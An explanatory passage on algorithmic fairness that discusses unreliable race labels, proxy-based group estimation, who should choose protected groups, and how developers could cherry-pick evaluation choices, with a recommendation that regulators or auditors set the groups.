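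*One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) cites research showing that medical records identify race less consistently for some groups than for others, and that observers often perceive Hispanic and Indigenous Americans inconsistently. A penalty based on such records would tend to work less well for the groups identified less consistently.

Some auditors have no recorded group labels, so they estimate each person's probability of belonging to a group from their surname and address. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) finds that the resulting error in the measured disparity is small when the probabilities match the groups' true shares of the population, but may be large when they don't. It recommends recalculating the disparity under several assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are. A developer who doubts the recorded labels could do the same. In the example above, a recorded gap of 13.5 points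 implies a true gap of 20 if 5% of labels are wrong, but about 16 if 2% are.

### Who should choose the groups

Antidiscrimination law offers a starting point for choosing groups, but researchers mostly study the attributes that are easiest to obtain. Simson and colleagues compared eight sources, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the rules on lending in the US and hiring in the EU. All eight protect religion, yet none of the 36 datasets in their review includes it. Three datasets include disability, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute. These gaps exist partly because data-protection law restricts collecting information about health and religion.

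Legal categories also leave open how to group people. The US government has classified people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so a comparison by official race would not reveal discrimination against them. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) adds that results depend heavily on how researchers measure race. For example, a lender's staff may treat people according to how they look, while a form records how they identify themselves.

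An algorithm can choose the groups instead. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) use people's features to divide them into groups and train a separate classifier for each. They want each group's classifier to be more accurate for that group than a shared classifier or another group's would be. The groups may capture differences that race and sex miss, but they may not match any that the law protects, and the method aims for accuracy within groups rather than equal scores. Wang and colleagues advise extreme caution when algorithms reassign people's identities, since an algorithm might assign a non-binary person a gender they reject.

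A developer has an incentive to choose groups that make the model look good. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that changing only how one evaluates a model can produce very different fairness results, and warns that a dishonest developer could exploit this. It proposes repeating the evaluation under many plausible choices and reporting all the results.

Because of this incentive, the developer shouldn't choose the groups alone. A regulator or the organisation's own auditors could consult the people affected, set the groups before training, and require a reason for merging any of them. They could still let the developer train on coarser groups where there is little data, as long as the published results include the finest groups and the uncertainty in each average.
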